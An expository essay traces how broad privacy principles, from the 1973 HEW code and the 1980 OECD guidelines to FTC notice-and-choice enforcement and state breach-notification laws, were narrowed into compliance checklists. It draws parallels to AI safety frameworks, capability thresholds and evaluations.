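# How broad safety principles become compliance checklists: the case of privacy and the test of AI safety

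## What does it mean to reduce a broad principle to a checklist?

A broad principle of protection sets an aim, such as reliable records about people or a safe AI system, but leaves open how to reach it. A compliance checklist is a list of items that an inspector, a judge or the company itself can mark as done or not done. Anyone who takes a principle seriously eventually has to turn it into something like a list, because a clerk or an engineer cannot act on an aim without more specific instructions. These lists differ in how much of the original aim they preserve.

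Privacy law has already reduced broad principles to a checklist. In 1973 a committee advising the US government proposed five principles for handling records about people, and in 1980 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted eight. Both sets are called fair information practices. Gellman (2025), in *Fair Information Practices*, describes them as the policy beneath many national privacy laws and dates the international agreement on them to the late 1970s. Cate (2006) argued in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles* that lawmakers in the 1990s and 2000s increasingly reduced them to narrow, legalistic duties. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, worked from a shorter list headed by notice and choice. Developers and governments now face the same choices about what to put on the list as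 they write principles, thresholds and tests for AI systems.

### The principles of 1973 and 1980

Elliot Richardson, then Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), set up the American committee out of concern about what computers would do to record-keeping. Its members heard more than 100 witnesses. They concluded, in HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), that computerised records now affected people far more easily than people could affect the records. Their five principles, in slightly shortened form, were these:

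1. No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
2. People must have a way to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
3. People must have a way to prevent an organisation from using information obtained for one purpose for another purpose without their consent.
4. People must have a way to correct or amend a record about them.
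5. Any organisation that creates, keeps, uses or passes on such records must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

The committee asked Congress to enact a Code of Fair Information Practice, with criminal penalties and a right for individuals to sue. It added a longer list of "safeguard requirements" to the five principles. An organisation would have to name one person responsible for each system, log every access to the data, and publish a yearly notice covering nine specified points. The principles therefore came with a checklist from the start, which the committee intended as the way to carry them out. Congress drew on the five principles for the next year's Privacy Act.

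The OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) are a non-binding recommendation. The OECD's experts wanted to protect privacy and also to keep differing national laws from blocking the flow of data across borders. When the OECD (2013) first revised the guidelines, it added material on accountability and data breaches but, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles*, left the eight basic principles unchanged.

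Sorting the principles by type helps show what a checklist can lose. Substantive rules govern what an organisation may do or what result it must reach, while procedural rules govern the steps it must take or the documents it must produce, whatever the result. Cate classifies data quality and use limitation as substantive, and consent and access as procedural. The table extends this classification to all eight OECD principles.

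| OECD principle | What it requires | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Collection limitation | Limits on what organisations collect; lawful and fair means; the person's knowledge or consent where appropriate | Mainly substantive |
| Data quality | Data relevant to their purpose and, as far as the purpose needs, accurate, complete and current | Substantive |
| Purpose specification | A stated purpose by the time of collection; no later purpose incompatible with it | Procedural in the stating, substantive in the limit |
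| Use limitation | No use beyond the specified purposes without consent or legal authority | Substantive, with consent as a procedural exit |
| Security safeguards | Reasonable protection against loss, unauthorised access and similar risks | Substantive |
| Openness | Ready means of learning what data exist, what they are for and who controls them | Procedural |
| Individual participation | Rights to see one's data, to get reasons for a refusal and to challenge errors | Procedural |
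| Accountability | The controller of the data answers for complying with the other seven | Takes its type from the duty at issue |

In the 1973 list, the reliability clause is clearly substantive, while the access and correction clauses are procedural. The ban on secret systems is also procedural in practice, because an organisation satisfies it by publishing a notice. The clause on new purposes is both substantive and procedural, because it limits how data can be used but allows new uses with consent.

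The early principles were already partly procedural, since the committee defined privacy itself in terms of procedures. Earlier writers had defined it as the individual's control over information. The committee thought this one-sided, because most records serve both the person and the organisation, and it proposed that records be "governed by procedures that afford the individual a right to participate". It acknowledged that this definition could not determine in advance which data an organisation should record, or why.

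Both documents were also meant to be applied with judgement. The OECD's explanatory memorandum warns against applying the Guidelines "in a mechanistic way". It calls the distinctions between the principles "somewhat artificial", since they overlap and should be studied as a whole. *Don't fear privacy protection* (Gellman, 1998), a column for government officials, calls fair information practices a checklist and then explains why it is hard to complete. A hospital should meet a higher standard of data quality than a pizza delivery company, because a wrong medical record could kill somebody. A checklist can include "data quality" but can't easily specify how much of it a given set of records needs.

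### Narrowing and weakening

Reducing a principle can mean narrowing it, which replaces a broad aim with fewer or more easily checked criteria, or weakening it, which lowers what it demands, and the two are easy to confuse.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the American law on credit bureaus, shows how a broad principle can be narrowed. Its stated purpose was that bureaus should act with fairness, impartiality and respect for privacy. For old information, as the HEW committee described the law in 1973, it turned that purpose into a set of time limits. A bureau could not report a bankruptcy after 14 years, or a lawsuit, a paid tax lien, an arrest or other adverse item after seven, except for large loans, large life-insurance policies and well-paid jobs. The committee's own safeguard was much broader, requiring data to be as timely as fairness required in any decision about the person. A clerk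 can check the statute's limits with a calendar, but nobody can check the committee's safeguard that way. The fixed limits suit some cases poorly. A six-year-old debt stays in the file of someone who has paid every bill since, while an eight-year-old judgment drops out even if it is still relevant to the risk. But the limits are not obviously weaker than the safeguard, since they are stricter about that old judgment. They are also still substantive, because they control what the report may contain.

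The two founding documents' rules on new uses of old data show how a principle can be weakened without becoming easier to check. Under the committee's safeguards, an organisation that widened its purposes had to revise its public notice and get prior consent from every person already in the system. Under the OECD text, it may adopt a new purpose without asking anyone, provided that it specifies the purpose and that the purpose is "not incompatible" with the original one. The organisation has less to do, but its compliance is, if anything, harder to check, because compatibility is a matter of opinion, whereas a missing consent form is a matter of fact. The OECD text was not weaker throughout, though. It called for limits on collection itself, which none of the five American principles did, and it described itself as a minimum that countries could exceed.

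### From use limitation to a sentence in a privacy policy

Four questions bring out what has happened to a principle in any particular case:

- Which harms does the rule still cover?
- Does it govern results or steps?
- Who writes the criterion?
- What counts as proof?

Who writes the checklist matters because organisations subject to a law can come to shape what the law means, a process the sociologist Lauren Edelman called legal endogeneity.

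One example that worried the HEW committee illustrates use limitation. Driver-licence files usually held medical information about disabilities, and a mailing-list business might want names selected on that basis. The use-limitation rule in the 1973 safeguards was meant to prevent injury from unexpected uses, even when the data were accurate and the files well kept. It governed the result by barring any use outside the stated purposes "as reasonably understood by the individual", unless that person had explicitly given informed consent. The agency wrote its own statement of purposes, but the test was how an ordinary driver would understand it. The evidence of compliance was the log of every access and use, together with the consents. An agency that sold the names without asking would have broken the rule, regardless of its paperwork.

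A modern privacy policy can leave the same questions unanswered. *Comments of Prof. Steven M. Bellovin* (2018), a submission to the US Commerce Department by a computer scientist and former FTC chief technologist, quotes several such policies. Dow Jones, publisher of the Wall Street Journal, told readers that information about them "can be used to understand use across sites and devices", to improve products, recommend content and show advertisements. Another company said it "may collect" information from "business partners, contractors and other third parties", which leaves a reader unsure whether it will collect anything, from whom, or what.

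A policy sentence this broad protects people only from deception, because the company must not do what its policy rules out, and the policy rules out very little. The company's duty is to publish the policy, but it also writes the criterion it is judged by and chooses how broad to make it. To show compliance, it needs only the published page and no practice that contradicts it. The principle has been both narrowed and weakened, since the policy still uses the words "use" and "purpose" but has mostly lost the limit on them.

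The 1973 rule was arguably never as strong as it looks, because consent was always its weak point. The law professor Arthur Miller told a Senate subcommittee in 1967 that too many people treated consent as a "universal solvent". Few citizens would study a consent form, he said, and an agency could extract a signature by making it a condition of a job or a contract. Bellovin goes further, arguing that the volume of data and the obscurity of those who collect it have made consent unworkable and the idea of a "purpose" meaningless. If that is right, restoring the 1973 wording would not restore the protection. Miller's criticism, however, applies only to the rule's exception for consent. An organisation that could not obtain real consent would still have had to keep to its original purpose. Bellovin's point about purposes is more damaging, because a limit on use needs a purpose to measure against.

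### Why regulators, companies and courts want checkable criteria

Checkable criteria still have legitimate advantages. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that a precise rule typically costs more to write than an open standard such as "reasonable care", but less to apply, because under a standard each person has to work out what it means before acting and each judge has to work it out again afterwards. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A business that handles the same kind of record millions of times saves a lot under a precise rule, and the predictability is valuable too.

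Fixed rules also make equal treatment easier. A seven-year limit on credit report entries is the same for every applicant and credit bureau, while two conscientious officials could disagree about whether an identical entry is still "timely". Discretion also makes it easier for organisations to exempt themselves. The HEW committee warned that the law would fail in its aim if organisations could decide when and how far to follow the safeguards.

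The committee also considered enforcement by a federal agency that would license every computerised record system, but rejected the idea as complicated, costly and short of public support. It relied instead on lawsuits, which meant the courts needed something definite to apply. The committee thought a bare right to privacy "without precise and elaborate definition" would not help people.

A later case supported the point about courts. The FTC had ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to adopt a range of data-security measures and bring its programme up to a reasonable standard. In June 2018 a federal appeals court vacated the order in *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission*, an opinion by Circuit Judge Tjoflat (2018). The order did not tell the company to stop any particular act. It held LabMD to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", a phrase highlighted by the law firm Dechert, and would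 have left a trial court to manage the overhaul of the company's security. Justia's summary, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), says the judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice. They vacated the order because it was vague, and left the underlying duty undecided. The ruling still had a wide practical effect, because most of the FTC's existing data-security settlements used similar language, according to the law firm Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), and the agency might now have to tailor its orders to specific deficiencies.

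The debate on AI involves the same trade-off. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, that advanced AI systems should be safe and secure, with a rule that developers must test them for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Rules give certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Because the risks are poorly understood and safety practices are new, the paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision by regulators and outside parties, and moving towards rules over time. On that view, some narrowing reflects growing knowledge, and the danger is fixing the list before anyone knows what belongs on it. This approach depends heavily on the supervision, since the paper also assumes that developers' incentives depart from the public interest and that regulators have limited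 expertise.

### Five terms from AI safety

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. A model at the frontier one year may therefore be ordinary the next. A general-purpose model also has no single intended use, so it is hard to base a rule on its purpose.

A safety framework is a document that sets out how a developer will assess and manage severe risks from its models. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveys these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The December 2025 version covers twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

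A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine of the twelve companies had thresholds of some kind. Microsoft described its thresholds in words, for flexibility, while xAI relied heavily on numerical scores.

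Developers use evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, to judge whether a model is nearing a threshold. To assess biological risk from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic studied how much access to the model helped novices, tested the model on parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. A test that fails to draw out a model's full ability will understate the risk, and METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks commit to guarding against this.

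A system card is a document that describes an AI system to outsiders, often including the developer's evaluations and safeguards. Schuett and colleagues list system cards among the disclosures a regulator could require. The developer usually writes the card, so outsiders learn about the tests largely from the company that ran them.

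## How did fair information practices come down to notice and choice?

Congress based the Privacy Act of 1974 on the five principles of 1973, but the Act covers only records that federal agencies keep. It also created a Privacy Protection Study Commission to study privacy more widely, and the Commission reported to President Carter in 1977. Cate describes its recommendations as perhaps the broadest set of fair information practices in an American document, although most applied only to particular situations or kinds of data. The Commission wanted records to be accurate, timely, complete and relevant enough to be fair to the person concerned. It also thought organisations should not collect a few kinds of information at all, giving the example of arrest records in employment.

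Some of the later emphasis on notice and choice was already present in 1977, when the Study Commission wanted organisations to tell people more before a relationship began, so that each person could act as a check on unreasonable demands. The Commission held that an organisation that had declared what it would ask of third parties, and how, should in general "be constrained only from exceeding the scope of its declaration". Twenty years later the FTC was policing websites on much the same basis.

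Those websites had grown up outside most existing law. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) describes how people tried other legal routes and failed. An Illinois court ruled that American Express had not deprived cardholders of any value in their names when it sold those names to merchants. A federal court dismissed a wiretapping claim against the advertising company DoubleClick because the websites that carried its tracking files had consented. Passengers who sued airlines for breaking their privacy policies after the September 2001 attacks lost, mainly because they could not show damages. Meanwhile, companies had begun to post privacy policies voluntarily, partly to persuade politicians that they could regulate themselves. That left the FTC, which could act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost every industry and had been holding workshops on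 online privacy since 1995.

### What the FTC's list left out

Landesberg, Levin and colleagues (1998) wrote the FTC's first report to Congress on online privacy. They reviewed codes from the United States, Canada and Europe and identified five "core principles" that they considered common to all: notice, choice, access, integrity and security, and enforcement. In the chapter *Fair Information Practice Principles*, they called notice the most fundamental because people cannot make an informed decision about a practice they don't know about. The table compares the FTC's list with the OECD's.

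| OECD principle (1980) | Nearest FTC principle (1998–2000) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Collection limitation | None | A site may collect whatever it likes if it gives notice |
| Data quality | Integrity, in 1998 | Accuracy dropped out of the law that the FTC proposed in 2000, apart from a right to correct errors |
| Purpose specification | Notice | The company still states its uses, but no rule bars incompatible ones later |
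| Use limitation | Choice | A limit with an exception for consent became an offer of options |
| Security safeguards | Security | Little |
| Openness | Notice | A general policy of openness became a disclosure to customers |
| Individual participation | Access | Access became "reasonable" access, with its scope left open |
| Accountability | Enforcement | The FTC called it essential but listed it apart from the other four |

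The move from five principles to four, which took enforcement off the list, was mostly a change in classification. Cate dates the removal to 2000, but the summary of the 1998 report already treated enforcement separately, and the FTC still called it essential in 2000. The losses at the top of the table were more serious.

Looking for what the codes had in common does not fully explain those losses. It might account for the loss of collection limitation, which the American principles of 1973 lacked. But use limitation appeared in both the 1973 and the 1980 lists, with consent as an exception. The FTC dropped the limit and kept only the consent, in a choice principle that asked companies to give people options about secondary uses, meaning uses beyond those needed to complete the transaction.

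The FTC also recognised two kinds of choice. Under opt-in, a company must wait for the person to agree, while under opt-out it may go ahead unless the person objects. Opt-out was more common. According to the data tables in *Privacy Online*, the FTC's 2000 report, 218 sites in a random sample offered a choice about marketing messages, of which 71% used opt-out and 25% opt-in. Of the sites that offered a choice about passing data to other companies, 59% used opt-out and 11% opt-in, and FTC staff could not tell which the remaining 30% used.

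The FTC dropped data quality more gradually. Its 1998 chapter still told companies to use reputable sources, check data against other sources and destroy outdated data, so Cate's claim that data quality is completely missing from the FTC's principles is too strong for that year. By May 2000, the security principle in the FTC's proposed law required only reasonable steps to keep data secure. Consumers would have had to find the errors and ask for corrections.

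Congress did show that a limit on collection could work online, at least for children, but it gave adults no such protection. In October 1998, four months after the FTC's first report, it passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. According to *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), when a child joins a game or prize offer, the Act allows the site to collect only the information reasonably necessary for that activity.

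### Counting privacy policies

The FTC judged self-regulation largely by counting what companies posted. According to the FTC's announcement, 40 of its staff spent two weeks in March 1998 searching more than 1,400 sites. Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, ran two industry-funded surveys in March 1999, and the FTC ran another of its own in February and March 2000.

| Survey and sample | Sites | Collected personal information | Posted any disclosure | Posted a privacy policy | Addressed all four principles |
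|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC 1998, commercial sites | 674 | 92% | 14% | 2% | – |
| FTC 1998, most popular | 111 | 97% | 71% | 44% | – |
| Culnan 1999, busy sites | 361 | 93% | 66% | 44% | 10% |
| Culnan 1999, top 100 | 100 | 99% | 93% | 81% | 22% |
| FTC 2000, busy sites | 335 | 97% | 88% | 62% | 20% |
| FTC 2000, busiest | 91 | 99% | 100% | 97% | 42% |

(For 2000, the last column covers only sites that collected information identifying a person, which was nearly all of them.)

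The jump from 14% to 66% in one year in the share of sites with any disclosure is weaker evidence for self-regulation than it looks, because the two samples were different. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999), the testimony in which FTC chairman Pitofsky presented the 1999 results to Congress, explains the difference in its notes. The 1998 sample came from a business registry that took no account of traffic. Culnan drew the 1999 sample from the 7,500 busiest servers, which gave the largest sites a better chance of selection. Landesberg and Mazzarella warned that the two results therefore could not be directly compared, but a year later the FTC plotted 14%, 66% and 88% as a single rising series. Among the most popular sites, which allow a fairer comparison, the share rose from 71% to 93% and then to 100%.

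The FTC also scored sites generously. Its report *Privacy Online* (2000) explains that staff counted "This is a Secure Order Form" as a disclosure even if a site posted nothing else. To earn credit for notice, a site had to post a policy and mention at least one type of data it collected, one internal use and whether it shared anything with third parties. It could still collect much more data and use it in ways it never mentioned. Letting customers update an email address was often enough to earn credit for access, and one sentence about security was enough to earn credit for security.

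Small changes in these rules changed the results considerably. Under the original rules, 20% of the random sample met all four principles. When the staff required companies to let people both review their data and correct or delete it, the figure fell to 11%. When they accepted a choice about either marketing messages or data sharing, rather than both, it rose to 27%.

The counts showed how many companies had put anything in writing, which mattered because a reader or regulator can do little with a company that has not. But the staff scored what companies wrote, and could not tell from a policy whether it was complete or true. The scoring also did not cover limits on collection, so a site that collected ten times the data it needed could score as well as one that collected almost none.

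The staff could check sites' disclosures against actual practice in one area, third-party cookies. These are small files that can track a visitor, placed by outside companies, mostly advertising networks. Such companies tried to place cookies on the visitor's computer at 57% of sites in the random sample, but only 22% of those sites told visitors that this might happen. The 88% disclosure rate in the same sample was therefore a poor guide to whether companies disclosed a practice that most visitors could not see.

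The surveys also help explain how four principles became two. Access and security were hard to define, and in December 1999 the FTC appointed a committee of 40 experts, business representatives and advocates to work on them. The committee broadly agreed that each site needed a security programme suited to its circumstances, but on access it could only offer four options, ranging from access to all the personal data a company held to access to just the data it used for important decisions such as granting credit. The FTC observed that notice and choice "do not present the same implementation issues" and therefore reported a separate score for those two. Even on that shorter test, only 41% of the random sample and 60% of the busiest sites passed.

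Notice and choice thus became a separate category partly because people could agree on how to check them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2009), a digital-rights group, adds in *Refocusing the FTC's Role in Privacy Protection* that the FTC took the committee's failure to agree on access as a reason not to act in that area. The group thought this had limited the FTC's ability to promote strong privacy rules.

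The FTC wanted more than two principles and did not want to rely on voluntary policies indefinitely. In the FTC's July 1998 testimony, *Consumer Privacy on the World Wide Web*, Pitofsky presented a model law with all four principles and gave industry until the end of the year to show that it could regulate itself. In July 1999 a majority of the commissioners thought legislation "not appropriate at this time". In May 2000 the commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress to require all four principles by law. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* attacked this reversal. Congress passed no such general law, so the FTC had to work with the powers it already had.

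### How deception authority works

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Deception authority is the FTC's power to act against companies whose statements mislead consumers, and with a privacy policy it works like this:

1. A company publishes a policy describing what it does with personal data. The FTC said in 2000 that, outside children's sites, it generally could not require a company to have one, or to follow fair information practices.
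2. The FTC treats the policy as a promise to consumers, including the many who never read it.
3. If the company's conduct departs from the promise on a point likely to affect consumers' decisions, the FTC can bring a case for deception. If conduct and promise match, the company has not broken its promise, however much data it takes.

The FTC brought its first internet privacy case in 1998 against GeoCities, which ran one of the most popular sites of the 1990s. It charged that the company had misrepresented why it was collecting personal information on its membership and children's registration forms. A second case concerned Liberty Financial, whose Young Investor site asked children about their families' finances. The company told the children it would keep their answers anonymous, but it stored the answers in a form that identified the child. In both cases the FTC could compare a specific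 statement by the company with what the company actually did.

Suppose three retailers sell their customers' addresses to advertisers. The first promised never to share them, the second has a policy that it "may share information with selected partners", and the third has no policy. All three did the same thing to their customers, but only the first broke a promise. Its lawyers can remove the legal risk by copying the second retailer's policy, and it can go on selling addresses as before. A company that makes strong promises and keeps them also runs little legal risk, but it gives up freedom that a competitor with a vaguer policy still has.

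The FTC's staff found many policies drafted this way in 2000. One company stated that it "does not sell or rent user information to anyone", then listed business partners, sponsors and others who might receive it. Some companies promised to share nothing without "consent" but obtained it through a pre-ticked box at the end of a registration form. Many reserved the right to change their policy at any time and told readers to check back often. Some of these policies could still have faced a deception charge, since a misleading general statement can itself deceive. But the FTC would have had to argue that the overall impression was misleading, which is harder than showing that a company broke a specific promise.

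Companies could reduce the risk by keeping their policies vague, but Cate points out that the threat of enforcement also made drafters anxious to be precise and inclusive, which produced long policies full of legal detail. Either way, the company was still free to choose the practice it described.

Requiring companies to publish a policy does not solve this problem. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 made financial institutions send customers a privacy notice every year, even if nothing had changed, and let customers opt out of some transfers to outside companies. Cate counts only three substantive limits in the act's privacy title: bans on giving account numbers to outsiders for marketing, on obtaining information under false pretences, and on marketing transfers after a customer has opted out. Banks had to send notices but still had wide freedom over what to put in them.

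### Cate's critique and the call for the full set

Cate attributes this to American regulators changing the purpose of privacy law. He argues that the earlier principles were meant to protect people from unfair or harmful uses of data, and the later ones to give people control over their data. If control is the aim, people need notice to know what they are choosing, access to inspect the result, and enforcement to hold the company to their choice. Accuracy and fairness, which a company owes people whatever they choose, are then neglected. He observes that every item on the FTC's list except security was procedural, and that the FTC relied on its power over deception when it could have made more use of its power over unfairness.

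He makes a similar criticism of Europe. He considers the principles behind the European Union's 1995 data protection directive the high point of substantive protection, yet consent came first among the directive's conditions for processing data and could waive many of its safeguards. He writes that most enforcement actions in Europe, the United States and other countries alleged procedural failures, and few alleged substantive harm to anyone. He gives no breakdown of the cases, so this claim is hard to check.

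Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, also had a connection to business. When he sent his chapter to the FTC in 2009, his letterhead listed him as senior policy adviser at the Centre for Information Policy Leadership at the law firm Hunton & Williams. That connection matters more for his remedy than for his history. He proposed that the law concentrate on harmful uses of data, defining tangible harm as damage to persons or property, and restrict collection mainly where it was dishonest. Companies would pay for foreseeable harm only if they had been negligent or worse. Businesses that handle a lot of data would have good reason to like that. But the proposal would also have required companies to collect no more data than a transaction reasonably needed and to reuse it only for compatible purposes, which would have restored part of what the FTC had left out.

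The Center for Democracy & Technology largely accepted his diagnosis but rejected this remedy, so the diagnosis is hard to dismiss as a business complaint. Under the heading "The Forgotten FIPs", it urged the FTC to adopt all eight principles in the version that the Department of Homeland Security issued in 2008. These include purpose specification, use limitation and data minimisation (collecting only the data that a purpose requires and keeping it no longer than necessary). The group argued that relying on notice and consent alone puts the whole burden of protecting privacy on the consumer.

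The two sides differed most over what counts as harm. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted injury to include offences to dignity, such as a stranger reading someone's financial records, while Cate wanted to limit it to tangible damage. Under the broader definition, the FTC could address much of what its own list omitted without waiting for Congress. The Center pointed out that the FTC had already done something similar with spyware. In its 2004 complaint against Seismic Entertainment, the FTC called it unfair to change people's browsers and install advertising software on their computers, a claim that did not depend on any broken promise.

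### Was the older code better, and did the cases make up the difference?

Cate slightly overstates the contrast between then and now, because the FTC built on procedural elements that American privacy policy already contained. The HEW committee's 1973 code was partly procedural, and the Study Commission said in 1977 that it preferred, as far as possible, to let individuals weigh competing interests for themselves. But the earlier documents also included a duty to keep reliable records and a limit on new uses, and the FTC's list had no equivalent of that limit.

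Solove and Hartzog raise a different objection, about what the FTC did after it drew up the list. Almost all its privacy cases settled, so judges ruled on hardly any. Company lawyers still studied the settlements closely to see what the FTC would tolerate. Solove and Hartzog argue that the settlements came to work like common law, which judges build up case by case, and that they went well beyond making companies keep their promises.

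The cases they collect show this. For deception, the FTC also pursued companies that gave too little notice of a surprising practice, even if they had broken no promise. The unfairness cases they list involve retroactive changes to policies, deceitful data collection, improper use of data, unfair design or default settings, and poor security. The retroactive cases closed one of the gaps of 2000, because a company could no longer safely apply a new policy to data it had collected under an old one. Settlements could require a company to delete data, set up a privacy or security programme and submit to outside assessments. Even the GeoCities settlement had gone beyond the broken promise by requiring parental consent and offering people the chance to have their data deleted.

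The accounts disagree partly because they were written at different times. Cate published in 2006, and as late as 2009 the Center for Democracy & Technology wrote that the FTC had only recently begun to bring privacy cases for unfairness. Solove and Hartzog wrote in 2014, after the FTC had also taken a greater interest in data security. Their account shows that the FTC did more than enforce promises, but it does not show that the missing principles had returned. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, so other companies can only infer what the FTC would demand of them. Solove and Hartzog thought that the FTC's standards had become specific enough to resemble rules, but four years later the appeals court in the LabMD case found the FTC's demand for reasonable security too vague to enforce.

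They also said the FTC had the foundations to build a full set of substantive rules that didn't depend on what companies promised. Their unfairness cases already included improper use, so a version of use limitation had begun to come back. Their heading for collection covered only deceitful methods, so it did not include a company that openly gathered far more than it needed.

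## How did data breaches become the centre of privacy compliance?

The FTC changed its mind seventeen months after asking Congress for a general online privacy law. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* (2001), its new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon to legislate and called for "more law enforcement, not more laws". He cited the notices that banks had just sent out under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, calling them barely comprehensible. He also doubted that consent could work as a general rule. Lenders pass sensitive credit histories to credit bureaus without asking consumers, and he argued that the credit reporting system would collapse if consumers could refuse lender by lender.

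Muris proposed to start from the consequences of misuse and named three: risks to physical security, such as a stalker finding an address; economic injury, above all identity theft; and unwanted intrusions, such as telemarketing calls and spam. He planned to spend 50% more on privacy and still meant to hold companies to their privacy policies. He was tentative about data security, suggesting that the FTC might encourage it "perhaps through workshops".

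The FTC soon began to bring data security cases regularly. Its *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Consumer Privacy* (2010) calls the new policy a "harm-based approach" and counts 28 cases since 2001 against businesses that had failed to protect personal information. The early ones, such as those against Microsoft in 2002 and the clothing company Guess in 2003, were deception cases over false claims about security. In 2005 the FTC charged BJ's Wholesale Club with unfairness for its poor security. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's authority over data security in a case against the hotel company Wyndham (Qing, *Governing Information Privacy*, 2022).

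A policy aimed at harm could have covered harmful uses of data by the company that held it as well as theft by outsiders. Critics thought it covered too little, and the FTC staff report *A Proposed Framework for Businesses and Policymakers* (2010) acknowledges their complaint that the policy ignored damage to reputation and the fear of being monitored. Identity theft was easier to act on, and by then the states had given companies a specific duty related to it.

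### What California required

California passed the first breach notification law in 2002. Such laws require an organisation to tell people, and sometimes the authorities, when it has exposed their personal data. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) gives identity theft as the reason. The Los Angeles County sheriff had received 1,932 cases in 2000, more than double the year before, and victims had to act quickly to limit the damage.

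The table compares the original rules for businesses with the current ones, as set out in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025). The latest amendment took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (2025).

| Element | Law passed in 2002 | Law in force from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which data | A name with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity number, or an account or card number plus any code needed to use it | Also passport and similar numbers, medical, health-insurance, biometric, genetic and number-plate-camera data, and online logins with their passwords |
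| Which event | An unauthorised person acquires computerised data, or the company reasonably believes so | The same |
| Encrypted data | Exempt | Exempt, unless the intruder probably also took a key that could make the data readable |
| Deadline | "The most expedient time possible" | 30 calendar days, with extra time for police needs, or to establish the scope of the breach and restore the system |
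| Form of notice | Written or electronic, with no set contents | A fixed title, set headings, a minimum list of contents and type no smaller than 10-point |
| Notice to the state | None | A sample copy to the Attorney General within 15 days of telling consumers, if more than 500 residents are affected |

Both versions exempt an employee who acquires data in good faith for the company's purposes. Both also let a company give notice through email, its website and statewide media together if individual notices would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people.

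California's breach notification law has become both broader and easier to check. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Data breaches* (2025) explains that legislators added a deadline in days because of concerns that businesses were using the open-ended wording, "without unreasonable delay", to put off notifying people. The bill's author said that people might wait months, or even a year, to hear that someone had their data. The deadline was a narrower criterion than the open-ended wording, but it probably demanded more of businesses.

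In a working paper, Romanosky and colleagues counted at least 25 states that required notice of a breach whenever an unauthorised person had probably acquired the data, while others required it only if harm to consumers was likely. A harm test spares people pointless letters, but someone has to judge the risk. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy objected to a federal bill with such a test because that judgment would apparently be left to the company that had leaked the data.

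### ChoicePoint and the spread to every state

Few people outside California had reason to notice the law in its first two years. Then, in February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint announced that criminals had obtained personal information from its files. It first told only the 35,000 Californians affected, because only California required notice, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *California law on ID theft seen as model* (2005) reported. Within days, legislators in Georgia, where ChoicePoint was based, had proposed a similar law. The company then mailed more than 145,000 notices nationwide, using California's law as a guide, according to Claims Journal (2007). The FTC later put the number of people affected at more than 163,000, with at least 800 cases of identity theft.

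By the end of 2009, 45 states had breach notification laws. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) reports that the last of the 50 followed in 2018. ChoicePoint paid $10 million in penalties and $5 million in redress. The FTC also required it to run a security programme, with an outside audit every other year until 2026. According to TeachPrivacy, the settlement might have been impossible without California's law, because it had forced the company to disclose the breach.

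In the case that made breaches famous, however, ChoicePoint had sold the files rather than lost them to hackers. eWeek's *ChoicePoints Data Breach Fine Sets Record* describes the FTC's charge that the company sold financial information to customers who lied about their credentials and gave commercial mail drops as their addresses. ChoicePoint had failed to control who could buy its data and for what purpose, which is close to what the use-limitation principle of 1980 covered. The FTC's order addressed this by requiring ChoicePoint to provide consumer reports only to legitimate businesses with a lawful purpose. But other states copied California's duty to notify, which would not have stopped the sale.

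### Why a breach is easy to manage

Data breaches are unusually well suited to a compliance programme. Each has a discovery date, which can start a deadline, and a number of people affected. A company can estimate the cost of letters, call centres, replacement cards and credit monitoring in advance. The response is much the same each time, so the company can write it down and rehearse it. Companies may also insure against the liability instead of reducing the risk, which *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could* (Vaaler, 2023) lists as one reason to doubt such laws.

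Excessive collection has none of these features. When a retailer gathers more and more data about its customers, there is no particular day on which it starts to hold too much, and it receives no bill for the excess. It would have to decide how much data was too much before it could count the people affected. A harmful use that the company has authorised is just as hard to manage this way, because the company's staff regard it as ordinary business.

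In 2004, the FTC alleged that Gateway Learning had rented customer information to list brokers in violation of its own privacy policy. California's breach notification law, as it then stood, would almost certainly not have required Gateway to notify anyone. The law applied only when an unauthorised person acquired personal information, and the brokers had rented the data from the company itself. Names and addresses also didn't count as personal information unless they were combined with something like a Social Security number.

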